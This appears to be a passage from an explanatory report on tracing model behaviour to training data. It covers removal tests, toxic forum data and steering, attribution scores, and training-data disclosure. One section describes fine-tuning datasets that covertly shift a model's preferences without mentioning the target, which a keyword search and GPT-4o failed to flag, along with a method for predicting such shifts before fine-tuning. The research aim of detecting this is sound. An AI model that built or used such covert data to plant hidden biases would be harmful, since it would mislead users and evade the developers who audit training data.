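Documents that a search misses, such as paraphrases and misread scans, are harder to count. Suppose a corpus states a fact on 1,000 pages, and an experimenter finds and removes 90 percent of them. The remaining 100 pages may be enough for a model to learn the fact, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored much of what they saw 100 times. The experimenter could then wrongly conclude that the removed pages had no effect. A clear change after removal is therefore better evidence than no change.

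### When bad text makes a better model

The result of a removal test also depends on when the experimenter measures the behaviour. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, and varied its share of the mixture from 0 to 25 percent. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. One was steering, which finds a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activations away from it as the model writes. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for one set of test prompts.

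| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The toxic posts made the untreated model worse but every treated model better. Weak steering did almost no damage, leaving the loss on ordinary text at 2.65 nats for the 4chan model and 2.63 for the other. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more, raising its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the other model.

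Li and colleagues explain the benefit by how a network stores concepts. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some must share directions. They measure the entanglement of concept i as

max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

where each v is a vector of length 1 pointing in a concept's direction. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction of its own, and a value of 1 means that it shares one completely. In a very small test network, a rare pattern became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, its direction may overlap with those of harmless concepts, and pushing against it damages them too.

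The evidence comes from one small model with two runs per mixture, and the benefit of steering shrank when 4chan made up more than 10 percent of the mixture. The posts also added casual forum language and more text overall, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of toxicity. But it shows how judging documents one at a time can mislead. A method that scored each document by its effect on the pretrained model would correctly mark the 4chan posts as harmful, yet removing them would have made the treated models more toxic.

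Filtering out toxic text can have other drawbacks. *Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* compared 28 models pretrained on different selections of text and found a trade-off between benchmark scores and the risk of toxic output.

### Do attribution scores predict what retraining does?

Deng and colleagues checked attribution scores by removing single examples. In 2026, two other groups removed or changed larger sets of examples, one during fine-tuning and the other while training small models from scratch.

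In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated which fine-tuning examples taught a model to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence functions to select 2.5 percent of the fine-tuning data for each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers, and retrained from the same starting model with the same data order.

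Deleting and doubling examples are the most direct tests of the scores, but the effects were weak, varied between models and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Changing the weight by other amounts didn't help. Rewriting the answers worked much better. Models declined to respond more often when the answers were rewritten as refusals, and less often when they were rewritten to comply. Rewriting the selected examples also had a larger effect than rewriting the same number of random ones.

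The scores were therefore useful for finding examples worth changing, which may be all a developer needs to change a model. Explaining the model requires evidence that the original examples caused the behaviour, and this result doesn't provide it, because a rewritten answer teaches the model something new.

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested attribution in models with 86 and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch on half web text and half artificial arithmetic. The models had to learn to add and then multiply, although their training text only showed these steps in the opposite order. The researchers scored blocks of text with a trajectory-based method, then removed sets of blocks, retrained the models and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes in loss.

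The calculation failed over a full run of 30,518 steps because the estimated effect grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. Even 0.4 percent compounds to a factor of about 10^53, far more than the common 32-bit format can hold. Limiting the growth produced usable numbers, but their correlation with the measured changes was only about 0.2, which is hard to tell from chance. Over windows of 100 steps, the larger model's scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the measured changes.

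But when Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks barely correlated with the old one (at most 0.09). Patterns across whole types of text persisted. Worked examples and simple sums, for instance, were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

Deleting whole types of text gave clearer answers. The larger model solved none of the 200 test problems when all worked examples were removed from a stretch of its training, compared with 148 when the same amount of random text was removed. It solved 126 without the simple sums and 139 without the computer code. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so part of their effect may come from teaching the format. These are small models on an artificial task, but the results suggest that researchers can test claims about a kind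 of text more reliably than claims about a single page.

### Can a developer predict behaviour before fine-tuning?

Retraining is expensive, so it would help to predict a dataset's effect beforehand. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this for fine-tuning, using datasets that shift a model's preferences although the text seems unrelated to those preferences. For example, a dataset might make a model favour pandas without mentioning them. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in the data.

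Their method runs each example through the untuned model and averages the internal activations at the last token. It then adds this average, h, to the model's activations, a, while the model answers a test question:

a_new = a + αh

where α sets the strength of the push. If the model now names pandas more often as its favourite animal, the method predicts that fine-tuning would have the same effect. The table gives the share of answers that named each target for Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters.

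| Target | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method got the direction right for three of the four targets, but it greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan and predicted a rise for New York City when the share fell sharply. Wang and colleagues also picked the best result from a range of values of α. A developer who doesn't know the outcome may not be able to do this.

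The method takes roughly a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, so it could help researchers decide which datasets to examine more closely. But every dataset in the preference tests contained only examples that caused the shift. Wang and colleagues didn't test datasets that mix such examples with ordinary data, where the average would be less informative. A web-scale pretraining corpus is an extreme case of such a mixture.

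### What developers disclose about pretraining data

Researchers can't test a claimed link between data and behaviour if they can't see the training data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the official documents for 41 model releases from 17 families against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. The average release met 8.9 of them. The audit covers only models with downloadable weights, so it leaves out closed models such as GPT-5.

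Downloadable weights often come with little information about the training data. The 27 releases that provided little beyond weights met 5.2 criteria on average, while the 14 that also provided training code and substantial information about the data met 16.1. Part of this gap arises because access to code and data counts towards both the grouping and the score. No release met the criterion on overlap between training and test data, and only three met the criterion on the mix of subject areas.

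In 24 comparisons between successive releases, the documentation score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times. The first Llama report named its data sources and gave their proportions, but later reports described them only in broader categories. An unchanged score can also hide losses. OLMo 3 scored the same as OLMo 2 because it met three more criteria but missed three that OLMo 2 had met. A low score means that the documents didn't contain enough information, but the developer may still have done the work without reporting it.

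The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including closed ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". It covers public and private datasets, crawled websites, user data and machine-generated text. Developers must also describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026.

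A completed summary reveals much less than a corpus does. According to Maynard, who compiles the published summaries into a dataset, each one gives the amount of data only as a broad range, along with a cut-off date and yes-or-no answers about types of source. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the template requires less detail about licensed data. A summary can show a researcher that a developer crawled the web, but not how often a sentence appeared or which pages the filters removed.

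Developers were slow to publish even this much. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft. It found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The best summary, for the Swiss model Apertus, scored 93 percent for transparency, and Microsoft's document scored 33 percent. These scores measure how well a developer filled in the template, so a high score doesn't mean outsiders can inspect the data.

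By August there were many more summaries. In *Enforcement day is here!* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reported that it had assessed 39 summaries and that 20 were still missing. The group had difficulty finding summaries from Google, Anthropic and Mistral, which had put them on separate pages. Its list of summaries it couldn't find, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, though some of the listed summaries may exist on pages the group didn't find.

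### What an evaluation could report today

Suppose a model gives the wrong founding year for a small town. If it is an open model such as OLMo 2, an evaluator could report how many pages in the corpus give that year, how many of those are copies of one article, and how many pages give the right year. With enough compute, the evaluator could then replace the pages that give the wrong year, resume training from a checkpoint, and report how much the model's answer changed. The evaluator would also need to report several reruns on the original text, results on unrelated questions, and an estimate of how many relevant pages the search missed. This evidence could support a claim about the pages as a group, but a claim about any single page would be much harder to justify.

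If a model's weights are downloadable but its training data is undisclosed, the evaluator could still study its internal activations and measure how further training on chosen text changes it. The further training would test the effect of the new text, but the original source of the error would remain unknown.

For a closed model, the evaluator could report the wrong answer, how consistently the model gives it, and any information about sources and dates in the public summary. Common Crawl might contain the same error on forty pages, but the developer may have filtered out all forty or licensed a reference book that repeats it. The evaluator could also train an open model on those pages to see whether they can cause the error. Finding out whether they did cause it in the closed model would require the developer to run the removal test or let an outside auditor run it.
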